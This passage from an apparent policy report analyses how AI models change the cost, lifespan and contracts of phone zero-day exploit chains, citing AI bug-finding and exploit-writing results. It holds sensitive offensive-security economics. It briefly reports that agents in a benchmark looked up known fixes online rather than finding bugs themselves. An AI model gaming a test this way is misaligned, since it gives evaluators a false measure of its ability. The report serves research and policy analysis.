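If the scarcity view is right, simple bugs should lose value while full chains hold their price or become more expensive. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an internet policy research group, expects a "classic supply shock" for programmes that pay for each bug. Value should fall most for flaws that a public model finds with a generic prompt. Reports that come with proof and a tested patch should keep more of their value because they save the maker work.

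Both sides predict that bugs will get cheaper, so that alone would not settle the dispute. They disagree about how much buyers will pay for a complete zero-click chain that works on current, fully updated phones. A lasting fall in that price, for chains sold on similar terms, would be strong evidence against the scarcity view. A steady price would be weaker evidence for it, because a few established sellers could be building chains for much less and keeping the savings.

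The number of mid-priced suppliers is another test. Ellis predicts that the middle of the Western market will collapse by 2028, leaving a few premium suppliers and many makers of cheap tools, unless governments support it. If AI lets small teams build good phone chains, mid-priced suppliers should multiply instead.

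## The case that AI shortens the useful life of exploits

A cheaper chain saves a government little if it stops working so soon that the government must keep buying replacements. Some people in the exploit trade expect this, because the models that help sellers find bugs also help phone makers and rival researchers find the same ones. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026) coined the term "half-day" for the resulting product, a zero-day in software that AI searches so heavily that the buyer must assume it will not last long.

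### Why secrets may not keep

A half-day works as well as any other zero-day when someone buys it, but the maker is likely to learn of the flaw sooner. D'Antoine points out that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models to do the work they used to do in separate, secretive firms. The most popular products are the best training targets and also the ones exploit buyers most want to attack. A bug in such a product is therefore "halfway to n", or halfway to being an n-day, before a researcher finds it.

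Attackers who expect someone else to find the same flaw have a reason to use it quickly, as Pascal Geenens of the security company Radware argues in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (2026).

A bug in the OpenBSD operating system shows how easily a second party can find an old flaw. Niels Provos introduced the bug in 1998, and it survived 27 years of unusually careful human review until Mythos Preview found it. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) reports finding it again with three other models, including an open-weight model that anyone can run. Such an audit costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. But Provos already knew there was a bug to find, and it only crashes the machine. XBOW's Chrome chain is a better example of two parties happening to find the same bug, because Google already knew about one of the bugs in the chain.

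D'Antoine gives no figure for how long half-days last. The essay's main evidence is a steep rise in publicly reported vulnerabilities, which d'Antoine accepts is not a direct count of useful exploits. D'Antoine also runs Margin Research, a firm in this trade, and urges buyers to keep valuing half-days and work more closely with suppliers. Measured lifespans and rediscovery rates would be a better test, but the best-known figures date from 2017.

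The argument should apply more to some parts of a phone than to others. Google's fuzzing apparently missed the Dolby decoder on its own Pixel phones, so even a very popular product can contain code that few people search for bugs.

### Paying for a secret that the buyer can't check

Buyers want an exploit to themselves because another owner can ruin it. Max Smeets explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that if one client uses a shared exploit carelessly and gets caught, every client loses it. Each client therefore has a reason to use it before the others expose it, which makes discovery even more likely.

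Buyers have sometimes paid much more for exclusive exploits. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) analyses the leaked emails of the Italian spyware vendor of that name, which bought exploits from a freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov. He charged $35,000 to $45,000 for exploits against the Flash browser plug-in that he could also sell to others, and about three times as much for exclusive ones. But a broker offered the company a Firefox exploit for only 20 percent less if it gave up exclusivity.

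A buyer cannot confirm that a seller has kept a promise of exclusivity. Miller (2007) observes in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* that someone who sells information still has it afterwards. The buyer also cannot easily inspect the exploit before paying, because a seller who explains the flaw has given it away. Even naming the program and the type of bug may be enough for a skilled buyer to find it without paying. Language models probably make this worse, since a buyer with a good model needs less of a hint.

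D'Antoine compares the buyer to a customer who says "bring me a rock", without specifying which rock, and cannot examine it until after the purchase. In *Selling 0-Days To Governments And Offensive Security Companies*, the former broker Maor Shwartz (2019) describes a sequence in which the client tests the exploit only after signing a contract, and then pays. Before the test, the client may have little evidence by which to judge the exploit. A risk checklist in Zapparoli Manzoni's *Shaping The Future of the 0Day Market* distinguishes offers that come with a video or other digital proof from those with only a written specification.

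AI also makes it harder to tell whether a seller has cheated. If the phone maker patches the bug a month after the sale, the buyer may not know whether the seller resold the exploit, someone else found the bug with the same AI model, or the buyer's own operation exposed it. A promise of secrecy is therefore hard to enforce, and it is easier to tie payment to whether the exploit still works, regardless of why it fails.

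### The cost of access per month

If exploits expire sooner, the cost of a chain is a poor guide to the cost of hacking phones over time. A better measure spreads the development cost over the chain's life and adds the cost of keeping it running:

cost of access per month = *D*/*L* + *m*

*D* is the development cost and *m* is the monthly maintenance cost. *L* is the chain's lifespan in months, from the day it is ready until it stops working on current phones and the vendor has to build another.

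Suppose a chain used to cost $3 million and last 24 months. Without maintenance, access cost $125,000 a month. If AI cuts the development cost to $1 million but the chain lasts only six months, access costs about $167,000 a month, a third more than before. The new chain would have to last eight months to match the old monthly cost. In general, access gets cheaper only if the development cost falls by a larger factor than the lifespan.

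Maintenance changes this result only if AI also changes the cost of maintenance. That cost could fall, because models can help adapt exploits to new software, or rise, because phone makers release patches and new defences more often. The table shows both cases for the same two chains, using invented maintenance costs.

| Monthly maintenance, old and new chain | Old cost of access per month | New cost of access per month | Lifespan at which the new chain breaks even |
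|---|---|---|---|
| None for either | $125,000 | $167,000 | 8 months |
| Falls from $100,000 to $50,000 | $225,000 | $217,000 | 5.7 months |
| Rises from $100,000 to $150,000 | $225,000 | $317,000 | 13.3 months |

These maintenance costs are modest beside Ellis's example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 a month.

Slow sales also raise the cost per usable month more when lifespans are short. Miller reported in 2007 that high-end sales typically took one or two months and sometimes more than four. If two months pass before the finished chain is handed over, the six-month chain has only four left, and its cost per usable month rises from $167,000 to $250,000. The same delay raises the 24-month chain's cost per usable month only from $125,000 to about $136,000.

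The measure suits a customer that wants to be able to infect phones at any time. A government that needs to copy the contents of one phone once may care only about what a working chain costs that week, and it would gain from cheaper development even if the chain soon stopped working. A vendor with many customers pays less per customer, but more customers means more attacks, and each attack gives someone a chance to capture the exploit. A customer may have to reinfect even a single target after each restart.

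### Who loses when an exploit dies early

Contracts divided the risk of a bug being patched between buyer and seller long before AI could find bugs. Tsyrklevich found that Hacking Team paid Toropov about half the price up front and the rest over the next two months, as long as nobody had patched the bug. The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018) describes a split of 50, 25 and 25 percent over 60 days as typical. According to Ellis, Shwartz's brokerage paid nothing in advance, part of the price once the exploit had passed its tests, and the rest over three to six months.

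A shorter life makes these terms more expensive for the seller. If an exploit has the same chance of failing every month and lasts 24 months on average, a seller on the 50-25-25 schedule can expect to collect about 97 percent of the agreed price. If the average life drops to six months, the expected share falls to 88 percent, and the seller would have to raise the agreed price by about 10 percent to make up the difference.

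Most of the added risk still falls on the buyer, whose protection ends after two months. A buyer might therefore insist on six equal monthly payments, the first on delivery. The seller could then expect 90 percent of the price for the long-lived exploit but only 67 percent for the short-lived one. A freelancer who depends on one big sale may not be able to afford that.

Another solution is for the seller to replace exploits that fail, provided it has others to supply. When a Flash exploit was patched within a month of its sale, Toropov gave Hacking Team another for free. He had wanted to be paid in full up front in return for promising to replace any exploit that failed within two months, but Hacking Team was wary.

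A subscription takes this further, because the customer pays for working access and the supplier decides which exploits to use. Hacking Team believed that the exploit company VUPEN supplied one of Hacking Team's competitors with a constantly restocked set of zero-days. Intellexa's 2022 offer included a year of replacement exploits, which also put much of the risk of exploits failing on the vendor. A vendor with many exploits can bear that risk better than a customer with one, because the vendor's exploits are unlikely to all fail in the same month.

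### How vendors could make chains last

AI may shorten only part of an exploit's life. After someone finds the bug, the maker still has to release a patch and the target has to install it. Ellis judges that AI has sped up discovery but has barely changed how long patches take to reach devices. If an exploit lasts 22 months before the maker learns of the bug and two more before the target has the patch, instant discovery would still leave it two months of use. Makers are also under pressure to patch bugs faster. Security Conversations reported in November 2026 that Google Project Zero was moving to a 30-day deadline for disclosing bugs.

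Vendors can also replace the part of a chain that has failed and keep the rest. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), Dowd said developers had to keep about five parts of a chain up to date. Suppose a $1 million chain has five equally expensive parts that fail independently and last an average of 24 months each. The first failure would come after about five months on average. Rebuilding the whole chain after each failure would cost about $208,000 a month, while replacing only the failed part would cost about $42,000 a month.

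This is a strong reply to the half-day argument, because a chain can remain useful after losing one bug. But it works only if the vendor can find a replacement quickly. Dowd noted that when a critical part is missing, all the others are useless. Some parts are also harder to replace than others, and Dowd described remote zero-click bugs as generally much harder to exploit than browser bugs. If investigators capture several parts in one attack, the phone's maker can patch them all at once.

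Keeping spare exploits in reserve avoids the wait for a replacement. Smeets describes FOXACID, a US National Security Agency system that let operators replace discovered exploits and save the most valuable ones for the most important targets. But exploits in reserve can expire unused. A vendor that always keeps a spare $1 million chain with a six-month life must pay for two chains every six months, or about $333,000 a month.

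A reserve is also less useful if its exploits rely on similar bugs. Hacking Team worried that two of the Flash bugs it had bought were so alike that Adobe would fix both at once. Toropov, the seller, replied that Adobe never looked for similar bugs. He was right, and Adobe patched one but missed the other until Hacking Team's emails leaked. Exploit sellers can no longer count on software makers to miss similar bugs. On Security Conversations in October, Aaron Grattafiori described using language models to search for variants of patched bugs.

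Finally, a vendor can keep using a chain against devices that lack the patch. D'Antoine calls such n-days "historic half-days". According to Ellis, Chinese state hackers pass exploits down from elite teams to less skilled ones, often after someone has detected the first use. In 2021 several Chinese groups began mass attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers within 24 hours of the patch. This works less well on phones because many update themselves. A government that wants to spy on a particular person also can't switch to a target who is slower to update.

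### Faster turnover and larger suppliers

If the half-day view is right, vendors will replace their exploits more often and use new ones soon after building them. D'Antoine expects the half-day market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few, depending partly on which openly available models are best. Many sellers might use a new model to find the same bugs at once, and buyers would run short after phone makers patched them. Prices for similar exploits should therefore vary more from month to month.

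Contracts should change too, with longer payment periods, more replacement guarantees, and subscriptions for exploits that researchers used to sell outright. Instalments alone would prove little, because buyers were already using them in 2013.

D'Antoine also predicts that the lone hacker who perfects one exploit for a huge payment will no longer have a viable business, because buyers will need a steady supply. That favours teams that can automate the work and hold several exploits at once. The recent record is mixed. Toropov honoured a replacement guarantee alone, but for single Flash exploits rather than phone chains. XBOW and Calif have shown how much small teams can now build with AI, but neither company has had to keep a phone chain working for a paying customer month after month, which is where a larger team should have the advantage.

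## How far AI has cut the cost of finding vulnerabilities

All three views assume that AI has made vulnerabilities cheaper to find. It has for open-source software, where companies have published what they searched, what they found and sometimes what they spent. There is much less evidence for the closed parts of a phone, and the lowest costs people quote leave out the cost of most of the search.

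### What fuzzing did to the supply of bugs

Fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI vulnerability discovery. When companies first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster. According to Carlini and colleagues, attackers did, but fuzzers have since become an important part of software defence. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, launched in 2016, runs them continuously on major open-source programs to find bugs for developers to fix.

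Phone chains became more expensive in the same years. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who attribute the rise in broker offers to exploits becoming more complex and taking longer to build. Fuzzing may even have added to the difficulty, because it made simple bugs cheap to find, developers fixed them, and attackers had to look for harder ones.

Fuzzing missed, for example, a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Mythos Preview found it by reasoning about the code. FFmpeg numbers each slice of a video frame and uses 65,535 to mean that no slice is there. In a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets that number, and the decoder then writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and the random changes that fuzzing makes to a video file almost never produce tens of thousands. Earlier testing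 ran the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic.

Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from this bug. The bug's age is also weak evidence that finding it matters. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an old bug may sit in code that attackers can't reach, and that someone may have known about it privately for years.

Models also find kinds of bugs that fuzzers tend to miss. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports much better coverage of sandbox escapes, which most chains need and fuzzers rarely find. Logic errors, such as a login check that an attacker can bypass, are another kind. Fuzzers miss them because they don't crash the program.

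### What large searches cost per bug

Anthropic's best-documented search covered the OpenBSD operating system. The 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old crash bug, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash bug cost under $50, hence the "$50 bug". That price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and a single run would probably have missed the bug.

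Attributing the whole $20,000 to one bug would be just as misleading, because it also paid for the other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives a cost of at most $417 to $833 per finding. Some of those findings may be duplicates or have no effect on security, so a useful vulnerability could cost more.

A similar search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found bugs in the decoders for three common video formats, among others. Phones decode the same formats, though often with different software.

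Anthropic also tested its models on about 1,000 programs from the OSS-Fuzz collection, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes and Mythos Preview about 600. Fuzzers had already tested this software, but a single pass by a model still found many problems they had missed.

A search of the Firefox browser provides better evidence of how many reports matter. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 files in two weeks. The model reported a first memory error after twenty minutes, and by the time Anthropic's staff had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as security vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high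 severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

Of the 112 bugs Anthropic reported to Mozilla, 22, or about 20 percent, were vulnerabilities. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send every crash without first working out whether it affected security. Pesoli and colleagues treat the 20 percent as the share of reports that survived checking, which makes the model look less accurate than it was. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 proved to be real bugs, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) likewise reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from the search. An exploit seller would still have to pay someone to pick out the vulnerabilities.

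Anthropic did not publish the cost of the Firefox search. For illustration, Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 in model and computing costs. They assume an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000, possibly more than the search itself. The table adds the two costs and applies the same hourly assumptions to the OpenBSD findings.

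| Result | Search cost per result | Checking cost per result | Total per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD finding | $417–$833 | $50–$500 | $467–$1,333 |
| Accepted Firefox vulnerability | $227–$909 | $255–$2,545 | $482–$3,455 |
| High-severity Firefox vulnerability | $357–$1,429 | $400–$4,000 | $757–$5,429 |

For memory errors, the cost of checking is probably near the bottom of these ranges, because a standard testing tool can confirm them automatically. Logic errors take longer to check because no tool can confirm them as reliably. Models are getting better at judging severity. Outside experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

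Mozilla then built its own search system and found many more bugs with Mythos Preview. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that the model had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla credits both the better model and its own improvements to the system around it, so the increase from 22 to 271 does not measure the model alone. The first thorough search of old code also finds bugs that have accumulated over years, so later searches should find fewer.

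Mozilla gives no cost for this work, but more than 100 people contributed code to it. They spent much of their time fixing bugs and testing the fixes. An attacker can skip the fixes and tests but has to work out which bugs are useful. Mozilla usually rates a bug from the type of crash, without trying to exploit it, and most high-severity bugs can't compromise Firefox on their own. Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding the earlier Firefox bugs cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them.

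Cheap searching also can't find a class of bug that a maker has removed entirely. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with objects that its privileged code relied on. Mozilla redesigned the browser so that nobody could alter those objects, and later saw in its logs that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

### Repeating a search for a known bug

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* measures how the cost of one search changed as models improved. Xint, which sells AI bug-finding, asked seven generally available models to find a critical zero-day in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Earlier in 2026, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

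The cost of a successful search fell by a factor of ten in about two months. The drop since the first attempt is harder to measure because that attempt failed. If a longer run would eventually have succeeded, it would have cost more than $350, so the cost has fallen by a factor of more than 80. It is also possible that the older model could not have found the bug at any price.

This is the most striking price trend available, but it concerns one bug, and Xint benefits when companies believe that attacks are getting cheap. The company says the bug was not in the models' training data, which would rule out simple recall. A success rate would matter as much as the price. If $4.24 is the cost of a successful run and one run in ten succeeds, an attacker should expect to spend about $42.

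Searching for a bug that the tester knows is there also has a more basic problem. Pesoli and colleagues argue that such tests don't measure discovery, because most of the cost of a real search goes on looking in the wrong places. The tester has already chosen a program that contains a serious bug and knows when to stop. A real searcher may spend thousands of dollars on code with nothing useful in it.

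In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 344 known bugs from Chrome's JavaScript engine (V8), Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. They told each agent which source files to examine, what type of vulnerability to look for and what kind of crash to expect. The agent then had 90 minutes to produce an input that triggered the bug, and could not use a fuzzer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 49 of the 103 V8 bugs, up from 36 for GPT-5.4. Google had paid rewards averaging about $18,000 for 86 of the 103, so these were not trivial flaws.

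Across all three targets, GPT-5.5 cost $19.23 per solved bug, including the cost of its failures, and Opus 4.6 cost $71.58. Models that are cheap to run did worse by this measure. GLM-5, which anyone can download and run, solved only two V8 bugs, at more than $450 each.

GPT-5.5 solved 77 percent of the bugs in the Linux kernel but only 48 percent of those in V8. Programs use the kernel through a fixed set of requests, so an agent can search for a sequence that triggers the bug. To reach a V8 bug, it has to write JavaScript that puts the engine's internal compiler into a particular state. A cost measured on one kind of code is therefore a poor guide to the cost on another, even when the source code of both is public.

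Lee and colleagues also found that agents with internet access sometimes looked up the answer. One opened the exact fix for the bug it was meant to find, and another downloaded the original test program that triggered it. The researchers therefore reran the Linux tests offline. Anyone who tests models on public bugs has to take the same precaution, or the measured cost may be that of looking up a bug online instead of finding it.

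While looking for old bugs in V8, the agents also found two that Google didn't know about. One was a way to escape the engine's internal sandbox, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for it. These finds partly answer the objection to known-bug tests, because nobody had told the agents that the new flaws existed. However, the agents found only these two in more than 600 attempts on V8.

### AI-found bugs in phones

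Apple names whoever reported each flaw it fixes, and during 2026 these credits began to include AI tools. Expert Insights' *Apple Ships WebKit Fixes Early* (2026) describes updates released on 29 June, including iOS 26.5.2, that fixed around 30 flaws. Most were in WebKit, the engine behind Safari and other iOS browsers, and Apple credited researchers using Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex with reporting several of the WebKit flaws.

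Apple released iOS 26.6 four weeks later. In 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* column, Arin Waichulis wrote that the 26.6 updates for Apple's devices credited AI more often than any single release he had seen. 9to5Mac counts 78 documented fixes in the iOS version, more than a dozen in the kernel. Notebookcheck found two credits naming Claude, both in WebKit, or under 3 percent of the iOS fixes.

The share was much higher in August. MacRumors (2026) reports that iOS 26.6.1 and the matching Mac update fixed 29 flaws, 21 in WebKit, and that Apple credited nine of the 29, almost a third, to OpenAI Codex Security, a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1* credits one WebKit flaw to both Codex Security and a researcher from another team. They probably found it separately, as we would expect from the half-day argument.

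These credits are good evidence that AI helps to find real flaws in iPhones, but they can't show what the searches cost. Researchers may use AI without mentioning it, and a credit that mentions AI doesn't show how much of the work the model did. The credits are also weaker evidence about zero-click attacks because they are concentrated in WebKit. Its source code is public, and its bugs usually help with attacks through web pages, not messages.

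Some of the flaws AI tools have found are closer to those used in the later stages of an exploit chain. Xint announced in May that its tool had found two kernel flaws in iOS and macOS, which Apple then patched. In July it announced three high-severity bugs in Android, which Google patched. Waichulis, a columnist, thinks current tools are best at finding sandbox escapes on the Mac and ways round its privacy prompts, because these flaws are common and fairly shallow.

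Researchers can get much of a phone's software only as compiled code, which is harder to read than source code. Carlini and colleagues therefore have the model reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program. They then give the model both versions, so that it can look for bugs in the reconstruction and check them against the original. With this method, Mythos Preview found flaws in smartphone firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) that let Anthropic's researchers take full control of the phones. It also found flaws in closed-source browsers and desktop operating systems.

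Anthropic gives no price for these results, and the extra step adds cost and a chance of error. Xint, which gives a time rather than a price, reported in September that it took three hours to find a flaw in a Pixel driver without source code. The flaw lets any app switch off the phone. That alone is no use to a spyware vendor, but the search shows that AI can find flaws in closed-source drivers.

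Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares AI-found bugs with others across all kinds of software, from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Markovic's (2026) summary of the results, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, half of the bugs that AI probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest.

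| Google's risk rating | Bugs probably found by AI | Other bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium (remainder) | 3% | 3% |

The AI-found bugs were more serious on average because more were rated medium risk and fewer low. About the same share of each group was rated above medium, where one would expect to find the bugs that matter most to exploit buyers. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warns that the comparison largely reflects which code people choose to test with AI, since research programmes tend to use AI agents on sensitive code. Public records also undercount AI-found bugs, because they have no standard label for AI and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing them.

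### How much cheaper discovery is

Google Project Zero took seven weeks to prepare for and find the two bugs in the Pixel 9 chain, which gives a rough human cost for comparison. At $100 to $250 an hour, that is $14,000 to $35,000 per bug. An accepted Firefox vulnerability, at $482 to $3,455, looks four to seventy times cheaper.

The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because both Pixel bugs worked in a chain and most of the Firefox bugs would not. If only one in ten accepted Firefox vulnerabilities could be used in a chain, each usable one would cost about $4,800 to $35,000, and much of the saving would disappear. OpenAI later searched the Linux kernel and counted only flaws that the model had also exploited, which avoids this problem. Each of those flaws cost about $1,270 in model fees, and a Pixel bug cost 11 to 28 times as much. But an attacker may be unable to reach many of the kernel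 flaws from a phone's media decoder.

Experts who have already prepared can also find vulnerabilities cheaply. Once its tool for analysing drivers was ready, Google Project Zero found three bugs in one Pixel 9 driver within a couple of hours of reading. For the Pixel 10, it had two people examine a different driver, and they found a serious flaw in two hours. Their time would have cost $400 to $1,000, about the same as one of Mythos Preview's OpenBSD findings. AI saves such experts little on neglected drivers whose source code they can read, but far more for a team that would otherwise have to spend weeks or years acquiring the expertise.

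A tenfold cost reduction is a reasonable estimate for well-tested open-source code in which a crash confirms the bug, including WebKit and much of Android's kernel. The estimate may already be too low, because the OpenBSD and Firefox figures come from models released by April 2026, and Xint's price for the V8 bug fell tenfold between July and September. Many of the bugs that a zero-click chain needs are in closed decoders, drivers and firmware. Models have found real bugs there, in one case within hours, but there is too little cost data to estimate the saving.

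## How much of the work from bug to working phone exploit AI can do

Cheaper bug-finding makes phone exploit chains much cheaper only if AI also does a large part of the work that follows. Someone has to judge whether a bug is useful, use it to take control of a program, combine it with other exploits and get past the phone's mitigations. A spyware vendor must then make the chain work on many phones, keep it hidden and repair it after updates. In public demonstrations, AI now does much of the exploit writing, usually alongside experts. There is far less evidence about how well AI handles reliability, stealth and repair.

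### How long the work takes people

Google Project Zero spent eleven person-weeks writing its Pixel 9 exploits, which is the best public measure of how long experts need. Three of those weeks produced only a basic version of the driver exploit. The Pixel 10 does not have the same driver, so the team needed a new bug for this stage when it moved the chain to that phone. The bug it found gave such direct access to the kernel's memory that the team wrote a complete exploit in less than a day.

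Three weeks is fifteen working days, so a better bug made the same stage at least fifteen times faster. One fast exploit is therefore weak evidence that AI saves time, because happening to find a better bug can save as much time.

Commercial work costs far more. During the trial over its hacking of WhatsApp users, NSO Group revealed that its research and development unit spent about $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. The unit finds vulnerabilities and works out how to exploit them, according to *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. At the $100 to $250 an hour used earlier, $59 million would pay for about 120 to 300 full-time experts for a year, while the Pixel 9 chain took about a third of one person's year.

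Some of NSO's money must go to equipment and managers, and the totals don't show how many chains the company built. But the gap is so wide that much of the spending probably goes to work that a demonstration doesn't require, such as supporting many phone models and replacing exploits that stop working. AI would also have to help with that work to change a vendor's budget much.

### Choosing which bugs to exploit

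Official severity ratings are a poor guide to a bug's value in an exploit chain. Google first rated both Pixel 9 bugs as moderate, although together they gave an attacker full control of the phone without a click. Samsung rated one of them, the decoder bug, as critical. Google Project Zero complains that companies often give low priority to individual bugs that an attacker could combine to do serious harm.

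Experts still make many of these choices. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes an attack on the messaging app WeChat in which AI did most of the work, but staff decided what to target and how to test it safely. People also chose the targets for XBOW's Chrome chain.

Cheap exploit writing could replace some of this judgement. If exploiting a flaw costs about as little as it did in OpenAI's Linux run, a vendor can try every promising bug and has less need for an expert to predict which ones will work.

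### From a crash to control of a program

In early 2026, models could find bugs in Firefox but could rarely exploit them. Ben Asher and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the Firefox bugs it had found into exploits, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded twice. Both exploits were crude and worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed.

By April a newer model had made that result obsolete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine in which models started from 50 categories of crash and had five attempts at each. To succeed fully, a model had to write an exploit that copied a secret into another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do.

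| Model | Attempts with at least partial success, out of 250 | Attempts with full success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 (4.4%) | About 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 (15.2%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 210 (84.0%) | 181 (72.4%) |

If "several hundred" attempts means 250 to 500, each of the earlier attempts cost roughly $8 to $16, and each successful exploit cost $2,000. Even if an attempt with Mythos Preview cost five times as much, its higher success rate would lower the cost of an exploit to roughly $55 to $110.

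That price is for an exploit against an engine running without the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. Many of the 181 successes may also rely on the same few bugs, which is presumably why Anthropic repeated the test with the top two bugs removed.

Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Academic researchers working with Anthropic soon produced two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes both in its index of cyber ability. The group concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting flaws and much better at it than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some people had doubted this because they had tested an earlier version of the model, or because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

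In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 at least matched June's Mythos 5 across its cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both new benchmarks. The scores are good evidence that models are getting better at writing exploits, but we can't use them to estimate how many weeks a model would save on a phone exploit chain.

### A zero-click attack on WeChat

Calif's WeChat attack, published in September 2026, is more direct evidence about phones. The attacker calls the victim and takes over their WeChat account while the phone is still ringing. The attacker can then use that account to call the victim's contacts and take over their accounts the same way. Calif demonstrated this on an iPhone 17e and two Pixel 10a phones. The caller has to be on the victim's friend list, but an attacker could first compromise one of those friends.

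According to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, WeChat's owner Tencent confirmed the flaw and says it has fixed it. Nobody has reported a real attack that used it.

Calif says its team took about two days with AI to find the bug and write the first exploit. Its timeline shows that the engineers finished the Android exploit a week after learning of the bug, but WeChat had banned the team's accounts for about four of those days. They finished an iOS exploit three days later and the polished worm nine days after that.

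Project Zero needed eight person-weeks to exploit the Dolby decoder, which was also the entry stage of a zero-click attack. Calif doesn't say how many people worked on the WeChat exploit, but even five people working both days would have taken only two person-weeks, including the search for the bug. If AI generally cut the time needed to write an exploit to a quarter, the 21 weeks estimated for a Pixel 9 with working mitigations would fall to about five. The WeChat bug may have been easier to exploit, though, so a fourfold saving is plausible but unproven.

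### Joining exploits into a chain

An attacker who controls WeChat does not yet control the phone. Calif says other iOS and Android bugs it has reported could extend the attack to the whole device, but its demonstration goes no further than the WeChat account. A government that wants to read messages in other apps would need further exploits.

In *OEMpocalypse Now*, Maar (2026), who works for Calif, describes building three exploit chains for these later stages on Android. Each starts in an ordinary app with no special permissions and ends with full control of the phone. The chains cover Samsung's recent flagship phones, many Xiaomi phones, and recent flagships from Oppo, OnePlus and Realme. The WeChat attack ends inside an ordinary app, so in principle it could lead into one of these chains, but Calif demonstrated the attack and the chains on different phones. Maar doesn't mention any use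 of AI.

The evidence that AI can help combine exploits into chains comes mainly from work on computers, including XBOW's Chrome chain and the five chains that an unreleased Anthropic model built in lab tests. The iPhone chain that Calif refuses to sell may be an example on phones, since the company works closely with AI models.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple designed its newest major defence with spyware in mind. When it announced the defence in September 2025, Apple wrote that the known spyware chains for iOS, like those for Windows and Android, exploit memory errors (quoted in Willison, 2025). These errors let an attacker read or change memory that a program should not touch.

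Memory Integrity Enforcement gives each block of memory a secret tag. As Cult of Mac explains, the hardware stops any attempt to use the memory without the right tag and logs the event. The tag has 16 possible values, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 16 tries, but every wrong guess risks exposing the attack. Apple claims the defence makes spyware attacks drastically more expensive to develop. Apple says it requires an A19 or M5 chip or later, so older iPhones don't have it.

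Calif's Mac exploit tests Apple's claim. Three people went from finding the bugs to a polished exploit in about five days, or three person-weeks if they all worked full-time. Project Zero spent the same number of person-weeks on its basic Pixel 9 driver exploit, but the Pixel's kernel was a much easier target because the randomisation of its position in memory did not work. The comparison suggests that experts with a good model can overcome a much stronger defence without much more effort.

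The two bugs made the exploit easier to write. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published in July after Apple released fixes, describes them as especially powerful for exploiting a modern Apple kernel. Exploiting weaker bugs might have taken far longer or failed altogether. Calif also invited other people and AI systems to exploit the same two bugs, because it considers Apple's kernel one of the hardest tests of AI-assisted exploit writing. Calif's own exploit covers only the kernel stage.

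The defence may therefore raise costs mainly by reducing the number of bugs an attacker can use. Calif expects AI to find so many bugs that some will inevitably be powerful enough to survive it. If only one kernel flaw in twenty did, finding and testing twenty would cost about $25,000 at the $1,270 OpenAI paid for each Linux flaw. Apple's kernel may well cost more to search, but an exploit vendor could afford many times that amount.

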